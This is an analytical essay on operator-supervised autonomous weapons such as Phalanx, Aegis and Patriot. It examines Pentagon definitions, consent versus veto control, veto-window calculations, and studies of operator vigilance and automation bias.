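# Operator-supervised weapons with a veto, and the claim that they will be used mainly for defence

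## What an operator-supervised weapon is

Once someone has switched it on, an operator-supervised weapon can pick out targets and fire at them without further orders, while a person watches and can stop it. The best-known example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided Gatling gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980 to shoot down missiles and aircraft at close range. A sailor normally controls the gun directly. When more threats come in than one person can track, the sailor can switch the gun to an automatic mode, which engages them faster than any human could. The sailor then watches and stops the firing if something looks wrong.

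Governments and manufacturers usually claim that the operator keeps control of these weapons and that their use is mainly defensive. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, makes both claims for the Phalanx, a gun the US Navy has recently used in the Red Sea against missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. Michael Horowitz is a political scientist whose former office in the Pentagon rewrote US policy on autonomy in weapons. He calls the gun "purely defensive" and says that humans exercise judgment when a commander authorises the system and a sailor turns on its automatic mode. Both decisions come before the automatic mode has found a target. The word "supervised" suggests that the operator can also stop the gun later. A weapon may allow a lot of one kind of control and very little of the other.

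### Three classes of weapon

There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. Much of the vocabulary comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012; the latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to a July 2026 Just Security article, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. That period has ended, and no revised text seems to be public.

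The directive's scheme depends on two verbs, "select" and "engage". The 2023 glossary defines selecting a target as the "identification" of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. The 2012 edition used "determination", which is a stronger word. A radar can identify a missile, but determining that someone should attack it sounds more like a decision. The glossary does not define "engage". In ordinary military use it means to attack the target, but the directive does not specify whether an engagement starts when the radar locks on, when the gun fires or at some other point.

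A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. The machine may do nearly everything else, including finding and tracking possible targets, pointing them out to the operator, ranking the selected ones, timing the shot and steering the missile to its target. A specific target group must be something like one particular flight of enemy aircraft, not a model of aircraft. The operator's selection is a form of consent, meaning an act required for the engagement to go ahead.

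Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Phalanx in automatic mode meets this definition because its rules describe a kind of target, and no sailor has picked the particular missile. An autonomous weapon is operator-supervised if an operator can step in and stop its engagements, and stopping one is a veto. An autonomous weapon that no operator can stop after activation is unsupervised. The Pentagon has no separate name for this class, which most people call "fully autonomous".

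In their think-tank working paper *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) similarly sort weapons by where the human stands relative to a "loop" of selecting and engaging targets.

| Class | Loop term | The operator's part | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | In the loop | Selects the target or specific group (consent) | No attack |
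| Operator-supervised | On the loop | Can stop an engagement (veto) | The attack goes ahead |
| Unsupervised autonomous | Out of the loop | Cannot stop the weapon after activation | The attack goes ahead |

The right-hand column holds the practical difference. With a distracted or absent operator, a semi-autonomous weapon stays silent and a supervised one keeps firing.

A weapon's class depends on whether people choose its targets or supervise that choice, not on how sophisticated its sensors are. Scharre and Horowitz compare two weapons that both home in on enemy radars. The American HARM missile has a range of 90 kilometres and stays in the air for about four and a half minutes, so its crew has to launch it at a radar they already know about. It therefore counts as semi-autonomous. The Israeli Harpy can fly for at least 2.7 hours over a range of 500 kilometres. Its operators send it to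 search an area without knowing which radar it will hit, and nobody supervises the choice. In 2015 they found no other loitering munition (a weapon that circles while it searches) in service that worked like this. Just Security cites a more recent candidate, the Russian V2U, which can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous when Russia deployed it in February 2025.

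Horowitz has since argued for giving up the loop terms. He thinks they suggest that people oversee a weapon continuously during combat, which isn't true even of ordinary missiles. He reports that the US government has resisted "meaningful human control", the phrase treaty campaigners prefer, on similar grounds. He is right about a missile in flight. The objection is weaker for a ship's gun, because it matters a good deal whether the gun needs an operator's approval to fire or will fire unless the operator stops it.

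### A subset of autonomous weapons

The directive's glossary expressly includes operator-supervised weapons in its definition of autonomous weapons. A Phalanx in automatic mode is therefore an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, even though a sailor can stop it.

Everyday debate and some official summaries treat supervised weapons as separate from autonomous ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a short briefing for members of the US Congress, applies the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to "lethal autonomous weapon systems", a term the directive's glossary does not define. It equates these systems with "full autonomy" and "human out of the loop", and wrongly says that the directive contrasts them with supervised weapons. The primer also quotes the older phrase "human operator", although the Pentagon removed the word "human" in 2023,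 as Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out. Reliance on the older wording would not justify the mistake, because the 2012 edition already counted supervised weapons as autonomous.

The distinction between supervised and unsupervised weapons matters. The primer's opening paragraph describes lethal autonomous weapons as "not yet in widespread development". That may be true of unsupervised weapons, but it is false of the class in the quoted definition, which has been deployed at sea since 1980. Scharre and Horowitz have a milder form of the same problem. They start from the premise that autonomous weapons generally do not exist yet, so they have to treat the supervised defences of some 30 countries as a "notable exception". A government that promises never to field "fully autonomous" weapons has, on the usual reading of those words,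 made no promise about supervised ones.

Official statements can confuse the classes in the same way. Bloomberg reported in June 2026, in a story carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that the US military had revised its targeting doctrine in April. The new doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action "with human monitoring", whereas in current practice a human starts it. Asked for comment, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". A person who monitors a system is on the loop. Both statements may be true, since one is about the future and the other about the present, but anyone who takes "in the loop" to mean any human involvement will miss the change from consent to veto.

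### "Before unacceptable levels of damage occur"

An operator-supervised weapon must be designed so that operators can intervene and terminate engagements, including when the weapon fails, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This allows some damage before the operator acts, and it does not require anyone to approve each shot. A weapon meets this condition if its controls would let an attentive operator stop it in time, regardless of what the operator on watch actually does.

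The glossary has no entry for the phrase, which leaves open who judges what is unacceptable. The nearest help is its definition of an unintended engagement, which is broadly an attack on a person or object that the commander or operator did not intend to attack. That definition measures unacceptable collateral damage against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. Only the law of war comes from outside the chain of command. The entry for "failure" also tolerates some unintended engagements. It defines minimising failures as reducing these engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the objectives of the mission, and adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk. That is reasonable as far as it goes, since a weapon that never fired would be safe but useless.

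The condition protects more when damage builds up over several hits than when it comes all at once. If an automatic gun mistakes a dozen friendly drones for enemy ones and the operator stops it after it has destroyed two, ten survive. But if a missile battery mistakes a friendly aircraft for an incoming missile, the first hit does all the damage, and a veto after that protects only whoever would have been hit next. It is unclear from the definition whether the battery was never operator-supervised, because losing the crew was an unacceptable level of damage, or whether it still qualifies because the operator prevented a second loss.

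Scharre and Horowitz, who are broadly sympathetic to these defences, accept that engagements are so short that controllers may be unable to intervene before an inappropriate one happens, though they can still shut the system down afterwards. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, went further in a 2013 report that Scharre and Horowitz reprint in part. He warned that a machine may work too fast for its supervisor, or rely on information the supervisor cannot access. In such cases, he argued, the human is in fact out of the loop, whatever the official description. Whether this is true of a given weapon depends largely on how many seconds the operator has to intervene.

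### Modes and orders

A weapon's class often depends on the mode it is operating in, rather than being a fixed property of the machine like calibre or range. A sailor can switch the Phalanx between direct human control and supervised autonomy by changing its mode.

Whether a weapon is operator-supervised seems to depend as much on the orders given to the operator as on the hardware, as with the Altius 600 and 700 drones made by the American defence company Anduril. These drones can recognise and track targets on their own and coordinate attacks in swarms through Anduril's Lattice software. According to Just Security, Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop", which would make it operator-supervised. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive reportedly described a stricter arrangement, in which the operator must make the final call to engage or abort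 once the drone has found a possible target. A drone that needs the operator's consent to attack is semi-autonomous.

The evidence for this is thin, since it comes second-hand from an interview the seller gave three years ago. It is also unclear how much of the consent step is built into the software and how much depends on operating procedure. This matters because an armed force can change a procedure with a new order, possibly without outsiders noticing. There is similar doubt about a South Korean sentry gun that targets people. Scharre and Horowitz found that some sources say it has a supervised mode, while others insist that a person has to authorise each use of fire.

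The directive's wording makes such cases unnecessarily hard to classify. It defines a weapon as autonomous if it "can" select and engage targets by itself, and as semi-autonomous if it "is intended to" engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone that can do the first, but whose users intend only the second, fits both definitions. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz proposed using "intended" in both, which removes the overlap but makes the classification depend entirely on what the users intend. The Pentagon kept "can" in 2023. For its own approval process, it solves part of the problem with a separate rule that counts a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous.

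The Altius also matters for the claim about defence. The definition of an operator-supervised weapon doesn't mention defence, so it can apply equally to a drone that hunts in swarms and a gun that protects a ship. If supervised weapons are mainly defensive, that is because of which ones armed forces have bought and how they have used them.

### The systems in service

For a long time the facts were on the side of the claim. Besides the Phalanx, four systems come up again and again:

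- Aegis, in US service since 1983, links a warship's radar, computers and missiles to defend against aircraft and missiles.
- Patriot is an American land-based missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles.
- Iron Dome, an Israeli system, fires interceptor missiles at short-range rockets and shells.
- Trophy, also Israeli, sits on armoured vehicles and destroys incoming anti-tank rockets and missiles just before they hit.

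Scharre and Horowitz list all of these except Iron Dome as examples of the supervised class. They stress that, up to 2015, armed forces had used such systems only to protect bases and vehicles with people in them, and only against objects, with a controller watching in real time who was close enough to disable the system by hand. The objects they list include missiles, rockets and aircraft, though, and aircraft often have people inside. US policy exempts some weapons of this general type from senior review.

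The same paper is the source of the claim, still repeated, that at least 30 countries have supervised defensive weapons. The figure is more than a decade old and was always less precise than it sounds. The paper states in one passage that the 30 countries "have" such systems, and in another that they "employ or have in development" at least one. South Africa, for instance, appears in the appendix of selected systems only as the place of manufacture of a vehicle-protection system that had not yet entered service. The count also reflects a few successful exports, since the appendix lists 26 of the 30 countries as operators of Phalanx, Patriot, Aegis or the Dutch Goalkeeper gun.

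*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, includes a map of countries with "automatic" or "semi-automatic" air defences, which is not quite the same category. No later count of the supervised class seems to have replaced the one from 2015. The number today is probably higher, but any such count would measure ownership, so a navy that bought the Phalanx is among the 30 whether or not its sailors ever turn on the automatic mode.

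## How an engagement runs and how long the operator has to stop it

Once a crew has switched a weapon to automatic mode, the crew's chance of preventing a wrong engagement depends on what happens between the first radar contact and the shot. Phillips (1981), in *Battle Group Operations*, lists the steps for a fleet under missile attack. The defenders have to detect the missile, track it by radar, identify the track as a target and evaluate the threat. They then decide whether to engage, choose a ship and send it the order. That ship points a fire-control radar at the missile, computes a course for its interceptor, launches and guides it, checks the result and fires again after a miss. If the attacking missile starts 100 nautical miles away and flies at Mach 3, the defenders have less than three minutes for all of this.

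The sequence Phillips described before Aegis entered service has stayed broadly the same. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US Navy specification for ship manuals, divides air defence into detection and entry, tracking and identification, threat evaluation and weapon pairing, engagement, and engagement assessment.

### From first contact to the shot

The machine does almost all of the detection. The radar receives an echo, and software checks whether it is more than noise or a reflection from the waves. The operator sees little or nothing at this stage, and there is no shot to stop yet.

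The software then links successive echoes into a track, an estimate of the object's position, speed and heading. Several sensors may contribute. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, an extract from the US Navy training course *Fire Controlman, Volume 2*, prepared by Mellen (2000), describes the Ship Self-Defense System, which links the sensors and weapons of ships without Aegis. The system combines detections from separate radars, data from receivers that pick up an attacker's signals, and replies to friend-or-foe queries, which are radio challenges that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The operator now sees a symbol moving across a display. There is still no shot to stop, but this is a good moment to ask another ship about the track or call the aircraft by radio, because every later step leaves less time.

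Classification sorts the track into friendly, hostile or unknown. A mistake here is worse than a mistake in aiming, because software that has labelled an airliner as a missile may go on to rank it, track it and hit it without making another error. A Patriot console marks friendly tracks green, unknown ones amber and hostile ones red, according to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). The colour shows the operator the conclusion but not how good the evidence for it was. An operator who can correct the label at this stage can stop the engagement before any weapon points at the track.

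The next step is to rank the threats. According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), Patriot's software evaluates every track to determine which targets are hostile and threatening, and in what order the battery should engage them. It presents the results to the operators, who can overrule them. The ranking affects which tracks operators examine, because an operator who works down from the most urgent target reaches a doubtful track near the bottom late or not at all.

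The software must also pair each target with a launcher or a gun. Phillips stresses that ships must coordinate this step, because several ships firing at one missile waste ammunition that the group needs for other missiles. The operator sees a proposed engagement, which the Ship Self-Defense System shows as "recommend engage" and the Phalanx as "recommend fire". If the weapon requires consent, the sequence pauses until the operator acts. In automatic mode the sequence continues unless the operator stops it, which is possible only until the weapon fires.

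### Stopping a shot in flight

An operator who misses the veto window may still be able to abort the shot in flight, depending on the weapon, but no one can recall a bullet. General Dynamics' *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2024), a sales brochure from the gun's maker, gives its rate of fire as 3,000 or 4,500 shots a minute, or 50 to 75 a second. If an operator takes one second to react to the start of a burst, the gun has already fired up to 75 rounds, and the operator can stop only the rest.

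Scharre and Horowitz distinguish guided missiles that operators can control, abort or retarget in flight from "fire and forget" weapons, which nobody can recall. The SM-2, an air-defence missile that Aegis ships carry, has a radar receiver but no transmitter, according to the trade magazine Electronics For You. It homes in on reflections from a target that another radar is illuminating, so it has nothing to follow if that radar stops. The crew can therefore spoil a shot by cutting the illumination, although this doesn't show that crews train to do so or that the missile would come down somewhere harmless. A missile with its own transmitter can reach its target without the ship's help, so stopping it requires a command link or some other built-in means.

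An abort is more useful at long range. At a steady 0.9 km/s, an interceptor reaches a target 5 km away in less than six seconds, but takes nearly four minutes to reach one at 200 km, the maximum range that Electronics For You gives for current versions of the SM-2. So in close defence the crew depends almost entirely on the veto before firing.

The Pentagon's directive does not define when an engagement begins or ends, so aborting a shot after it has been fired could count as "terminating" the engagement. A weapon could therefore qualify as operator-supervised whether its operator has a minute to prevent the shot or a few seconds to abort it after firing.

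After firing, the system assesses whether it has destroyed the target and may fire again. The Phalanx does this on its own in automatic mode. If the system has fired on a friendly aircraft, the operator can still veto the next shot, but this helps only if the aircraft survived the first, in which case it is still on the target list.

### Levels of automation

The difference between consent and veto is older than the debate about autonomous weapons. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Sheridan later restated it with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), which is roughly the form people now cite:

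1. The human does everything, with no help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options down to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. The computer acts and then informs the human.
8. The computer acts and informs the human only if the human asks.
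9. The computer acts and informs the human only if its program calls for that.
10. The computer decides and acts, and ignores the human.

Level 5 requires the operator's consent, while level 6 gives the operator a veto. The computer may make the same recommendation at both levels, but if the operator doesn't respond, the weapon fires at level 6 and not at level 5. Level 6 is in practice the same as level 7 when the operator has too little time to read the display before the weapon fires, because the operator then learns of the shot only afterwards.

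Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted this kind of scale to weapons and reduced it to five levels. At the first, which Sharkey considers ideal, a human deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the second, a human chooses from a list of targets that a program provides. At the third, the program selects a target and a human must approve it. At the fourth, the program selects a target and the human has "restricted time to veto". The fifth has no human involvement. Neither scale specifies the length of the restricted time, so a system that allows one second for a veto is on the same level as one that allows a minute.

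Giving a whole weapon a single level can also mislead, because its radar may detect objects with no human involvement while the launcher next to it waits for a button press. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore rated four stages separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Scharre and Horowitz prefer to ask which tasks the machine performs, and they report that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, rejected levels altogether in 2012. Asking about tasks is sensible for describing a whole weapon, but the line between levels 5 and 6 is still useful for describing what happens when an operator fails to respond.

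### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes

According to *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, the operator fires the gun in the Phalanx's manual mode, but only after the system has identified the threat and recommended firing. The system still searches, tracks and evaluates, which puts this mode at level 5 of the ten-level scale rather than level 1. In automatic mode, the system also fires the gun, unless the operator uses a manual override to disengage.

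A Patriot crew can set identification to automatic or manual and, separately, engagement to automatic or semi-automatic. With automatic identification and semi-automatic engagement, the software labels the targets and a person orders the shot. With manual identification and automatic engagement, a person labels the targets and the software carries out the engagements. This second arrangement is hard to place in the directive's scheme, which defines selecting a target as identifying it for engagement. An operator who marks a track as hostile, knowing that the battery will then fire, has arguably both selected the target and given consent.

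In semi-automatic engagement, Patriot fires only when the operator commands it. According to the MIT slides, which rely on a newspaper interview for this point, a tactical control officer identifies targets and decides on engagements, and an assistant fires the missile. In automatic engagement, the system proceeds by itself, but the operator can override any automatic engagement decision, according to the Army manual. Having these controls does not guarantee that anyone will have time to use them, and Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

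Aegis crews can also work manually, semi-automatically or automatically, but they exercise much of their control through rules they enter beforehand. *Fire Control Systems*, a US Navy training text, calls these rules "doctrine statements", which define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. The Navy's specification for ship manuals also refers to doctrine that the crew enters by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions". One such rule might allow automatic fire at anything flying low and fast towards the ship and leave an operator to decide on every other track. The ship is then operator-supervised for some targets and, at the same time, semi-autonomous for others.

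The U.S. Navy advertises the automation as a strength. Its fact file, *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), describes Aegis as a total weapon system "from detection to kill" that can track more than 100 targets. NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, praises automation that "minimizes operator dependency". These are publicity texts, and neither they nor the training manuals show how often crews use the automatic modes in combat.

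### When the operator is silent

An operator may not respond because they are distracted or overloaded, or because the link to the weapon has failed. A consent system then holds fire, which lets real attacks through, while a veto system fires, even if the engagement is wrong.

Which default does less harm depends on the target and on what is at stake. Suppose that p is the probability that a track is a real attack, H the harm if nobody stops a real attack, and F the harm of shooting down something harmless. If every shot hits, firing by default does less expected harm than holding fire when

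pH > (1 − p)F, or equivalently p > F/(F + H).

If the two harms are equal, the system should fire by default only when an attack is more likely than not. If the wrong engagement would be nine times as bad, perhaps because the track may be an airliner and the supposed target is a nearly empty depot, the threshold rises to 90%. If the proportions are reversed, for example when an unidentified drone approaches a crowded ship, it falls to 10%. This calculation leaves out the law of war, which does not let a commander weigh lives against each other so freely. The threshold does not depend on the attacker's speed. A fast attack makes the operator more likely to respond too late, so the default applies more often, but speed does not determine which default is better.

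Overload also affects the two systems differently. An overloaded operator with a consent button may leave a few missiles unanswered, or may start approving everything. People tend to accept a machine's recommendation (automation bias), and approving by reflex is no safeguard. With a veto, the operator can ignore the obvious missiles and concentrate on the one track that looks odd. This is an advantage if the display shows what is unusual about that track.

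A veto is hardest to preserve when the link between operator and weapon fails. Scharre and Horowitz were reassured that controllers sat close enough to supervised weapons to disable them physically. The Department of Defense now also provides for networked defence, in which the weapon may be somewhere other than the base it protects. If the link to such a weapon fails and it keeps firing, it is an unsupervised autonomous weapon until the link is restored. Designers could make it hold fire whenever it loses contact, but an enemy could then stop it from firing by jamming the link.

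The directive has something like a fallback to consent. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. The directive also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for instance one that clearly shows which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. An operator who wrongly believes that the weapon needs approval to fire may hesitate, not realising that it will fire unless vetoed.

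### Calculating the veto window

For a target flying straight at the defended ship or base, a simple formula gives the longest veto window that the distances and speeds allow:

W = (Rd − Ri)/v − ts − tf

- W is the veto window.
- Rd is the distance at which the radar detects the target.
- Ri is the distance at which the interceptor must hit it.
- v is the target's speed.
- ts is the time the system needs to process the detection and show the operator a target.
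- tf is the interceptor's flight time.

The first term is the target's flight time from detection to interception. The operator cannot use the first part of this time, because the system is still identifying the target. The operator also loses the last part, because the interceptor has to launch early enough to reach the point of interception.

Suppose, as an illustration not based on any particular weapon, that a system detects a missile at 25 km and intercepts it at 5 km. Processing takes 10 seconds, and the interceptor needs 5.6 seconds to fly the 5 km. A missile at 0.3 km/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers the 20 km between detection and interception in about 67 seconds, which leaves the operator about 51 seconds to stop the engagement. At 0.9 km/s, it takes 22 seconds, which leaves about 7. Tripling the speed cuts the operator's time nearly eightfold because processing and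 interceptor flight still take 15.6 seconds. At about 1.3 km/s, the operator has no time left.

| Threat | Speed | Veto window |
|---|---|---|
| One subsonic missile | 0.3 km/s | About 51 seconds |
| One supersonic missile | 0.9 km/s | About 7 seconds |
| Sixteen subsonic missiles at once | 0.3 km/s | About 3 seconds each |
| One slow drone | 0.05 km/s | More than 6 minutes |

The third row assumes that one operator examines sixteen missiles in turn and that all of them arrive together. If they came 20 seconds apart, the operator would have about 20 seconds for each. More operators would also allow more time per missile, as long as they had the authority to decide.

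These figures are in a realistic range. According to *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, less than a minute passes between the first detection of an anti-ship cruise missile and its engagement. In the example, the defender must launch within 61 seconds of detecting the subsonic missile and within 17 seconds of detecting the supersonic one.

Detection distance matters as much as speed. A radar cannot detect targets far over the horizon, and Mellen notes that a higher antenna detects them from farther away. A common approximation puts the radar horizon in kilometres at 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the antenna's and target's heights in metres. An antenna 16 metres above the sea can therefore detect a missile flying at 4 metres from about 25 km away. Raising the antenna to 25 metres adds about 4 km, which gives the operator another 14 seconds against the subsonic missile but fewer than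 5 against the supersonic one. Phillips's Mach 3 missile is faster than either, but if the radar detects it at 100 nautical miles, as he assumes, the same time calculation leaves the operator more than two and a half minutes.

In practice the window will often be shorter than W. The formula assumes the weapon waits until the last useful moment to fire. A system that fires as soon as it finishes processing gives the operator almost no time, however far away the target is. Crews also have good reason to fire early, because it leaves time for a second shot if the first misses. If the defenders want room for a second shot at the same 5 km and need three seconds to assess the first, the window against the subsonic missile drops from 51 seconds to about 40. Against the supersonic missile there is no time for a second shot, even without a human involved.

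Close-range guns leave the operator even less time. Phillips puts self-defence weapons within five nautical miles (about 9 km) of the ship. If a gun system detects a missile at that distance, takes five seconds to process it and has to hit it 1 km away with rounds that take one second to get there, the operator has about 21 seconds against the subsonic missile and 3 against the supersonic one. In that time the operator has to notice and understand the warning, decide, and press the button.

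### Does speed require a veto?

Defenders of supervised weapons argue that some attacks are too fast for human approval. Scharre and Horowitz write that reaction times can be so short that humans could not physically approve each engagement "and still defend effectively". The directive refers to "time-critical or saturation attacks". The first kind leaves too little time for any decision, and the second requires more decisions than an operator can make in the time available.

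For a single fast missile, the argument strongly supports automatic fire but only weakly supports the veto as a form of control. Pressing a button to stop a shot takes no less time than pressing one to allow it. If seven seconds are too few for an operator to judge a track and approve the shot, they are also too few to judge the track and veto the shot. If 51 seconds are enough for a careful veto, they are also enough for careful consent. The advantage of the veto system is that the ship still defends itself when the operator does not decide in time. That may well be worth having, but in those cases no one has controlled the particular shot.

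The case for a veto is stronger in a saturation attack. Against sixteen incoming missiles, an operator must give sixteen approvals under a consent system, but under a veto system needs to act only to stop mistakes. Phillips expected fleets to run several dozen engagements at once and concluded that defenders would need "complete confidence" in their data. Arguments for the veto based on speed tend to omit that condition. An operator who intervenes on only a few tracks is relying on the machine to have classified the rest correctly.

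The argument is much weaker for a lone slow drone. At 0.05 km/s, or 180 km/h, the window in the example lasts more than six minutes, which is enough time to look at the drone through a camera and ask a superior. Small drones are harder to detect, but even if the radar finds one only at 3 km and the weapon must hit it at 1 km, the same processing time leaves about 29 seconds, still longer than many consent decisions should need. But if a hundred slow drones arrived together at the original detection distance, a single operator would have less than four seconds for each.

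Operators need not approve targets one at a time, however. If the radar shows sixteen missiles flying together, an officer has 51 seconds to consider engaging the whole raid and can approve it with a single decision. The weapon remains semi-autonomous because the raid is a specific target group. Group approval removes much of the case for a veto when the attackers arrive in a recognisable group, but it works less well when they come from several directions or at intervals. The approval must also cover only the tracks that the officer has seen. If it covers anything else that enters the same area of sky, it includes a friendly aircraft flying home behind the raid.

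An officer can go further and approve a defended zone before any attack begins, for example by allowing fire for the next hour at anything that approaches the ship below 50 metres and faster than 0.2 km/s. Aegis doctrine statements can work this way. Switching the Phalanx to automatic, which Horowitz counts as an exercise of human judgment, is a cruder version. Advance approval takes no time during the attack, so it can still be used against a missile too fast for any veto. But the officer has approved only a rule, so the weapon still counts as autonomous.

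Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) argue in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by SIPRI and the Red Cross, that the core difficulty is that the person who activates such a weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. They recommend combining three kinds of control: limits on the weapon, including its target types and where and how long it operates; controls on the surroundings, such as keeping civilians out; and supervision, with the ability to intervene. The first two can take effect before the attack starts, whereas a veto depends on how quickly someone reacts during it.

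The value of an approved zone therefore depends on what else might fit the rule. Far out at sea, hardly anything except a missile flies a few metres above the waves at nearly the speed of sound. Near an airport, a rule that covers the heights and speeds of ordinary aircraft could be disastrous, and seven seconds of supervision would do little to reduce the danger.

Crews also don't have to choose a single default for every target. The same rules could permit automatic fire at low, fast, incoming objects and require consent for slow drones and anything that might have people on board. Speed is a good reason to permit the automatic fire, but it is no reason to drop the consent requirement unless the slow targets come in large numbers or appear very late.

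## How well operators use a veto

Even with 51 seconds to judge, an operator may fail to stop a wrong engagement, because a useful veto also requires the operator to be paying attention at the right moment. A machine usually shows no sign that it is about to make a mistake.

The operator needs information that is independent of the machine's own classification, such as a camera image, a flight plan or a radio reply. The operator also needs the authority to stop the weapon. An operator who has to ask a superior first loses some of the time available for a veto, and one who expects punishment for a mistaken veto may hesitate even with formal permission. The control and its link to the weapon also have to work. Boulanin and colleagues count deactivation among the limits on the weapon rather than as part of supervision, which makes sense because a reliable off switch doesn't help an operator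 who sees no reason to use it.

A veto fails if any of these five conditions is missing. If each is present 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five are present only 59% of the time.

### What supervision does to the error rate

Three numbers give a rough estimate of how much supervision helps. Let q be the machine's error rate, meaning the share of its intended engagements that would be wrong. Let d be the chance that the operator notices such an error in time, and a the chance that the stop works. A wrong engagement then goes ahead with probability

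q(1 − d·a).

If q is 1%, d is 0.5 and a is 0.95, the result is about 0.5%. In 1,000 engagements the machine would make ten errors, and the operator would prevent just under five of them.

| Situation | Wrong engagements per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No supervision | 10 |
| Supervision with d = 0.5 and a = 0.95 | 5.3 |
| The same, with a stop that always works | 5.0 |
| The same, with a machine that makes half as many errors | 2.6 |
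| The same, with an operator who notices 90% of errors | 1.5 |

Perfecting the stop control hardly helps, because nearly all the remaining errors are ones the operator never noticed.

The formula treats d as a property of the operator, but d also depends on the machine. If poor radar data leads the software to mistake an aircraft for a missile, and the operator's screen shows the same data, the operator will probably make the same mistake. People also rely more on a machine that is nearly always right. A 2016 review, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more errors of over-reliance when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

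Suppose engineers cut the machine's error rate tenfold, to 0.1%, and d falls from 0.5 to 0.1 because the operator has learned to trust the machine. The machine alone would make one error in 1,000 engagements, and supervision would reduce this to about 0.9. The new system is much safer than the original machine with its more alert operator, but the improvement comes from the engineering, and supervision now prevents only about one error in ten.

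The formula also leaves out mistaken vetoes. If the operator in the first example wrongly stops 1% of the correct engagements, about ten real threats per 1,000 get through. That is twice the number of wrong engagements the operator prevents. Whether the veto does more good than harm then depends on what the threats and the wrong engagements would destroy.

### Watching for rare errors

Supervising an accurate weapon is mostly waiting. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar job, in which US military operators search sonar images of the seabed for threats. Real searches often find none. The paper analyses data from 36 active-duty participants, all formally trained for this work.

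The participants stayed awake for about 24 hours and did four search sessions of up to three hours each. In three of the sessions, software drew a dashed circle around each possible target, and the participant accepted or rejected it. The software missed some targets and circled some harmless objects. Its error rates were typical of systems in service, but the researchers could not publish the rates for security reasons.

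With the software's help, the operators detected targets about as accurately when tired as when fresh. However, when they were tired, their confidence was a worse guide to whether they were right, and they trusted the software less. That is a bad sign for vetoes, because an operator has to be fairly sure of a judgment to overrule the machine, and a tired operator may not know which judgments to act on.

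The accuracy result offers limited reassurance. The experiment cannot show whether the software, practice or something else kept accuracy stable through the night, because every participant did the one session without software while still alert. Participants could also go back to an image and change their answer, which an operator cannot do once a gun has fired. Each set of images contained ten targets, so participants regularly had something to find. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which people gave up searching sooner when targets were rare. The study measured the effect of hours awake rather than hours on watch, so it provides little evidence about a rested operator near the end of a quiet shift.

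Machines that raise too many false alarms cause the opposite problem. Smith and colleagues describe a "cry wolf" effect, in which operators respond less to alerts from a system that is often wrong. An operator who has stopped trusting the machine will veto more wrong engagements, but probably more correct ones too.

### Following the machine's advice

Automation bias is easier to test than vigilance, because the experimenter can give people wrong advice. In the largest such experiment with a military theme, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, showed pictures of aircraft to 9,016 adults in nine countries. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, using features such as wing and tail shape. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters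 decided at random whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of switching to follow the AI was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle of the range and 16% for those with the most.

These figures measure how often people changed their minds, not how often they were misled. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, about what they would have got by guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so much of the switching may have been sensible.

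A follow-up study by Horowitz, Kahn and Laura Resnick Samotin suggests that military personnel may do this task differently from the public. Horowitz and Kahn had earlier argued that there was no reason to expect a difference. In May 2025 the three researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first survey. The analysis used the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the picture. The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%.

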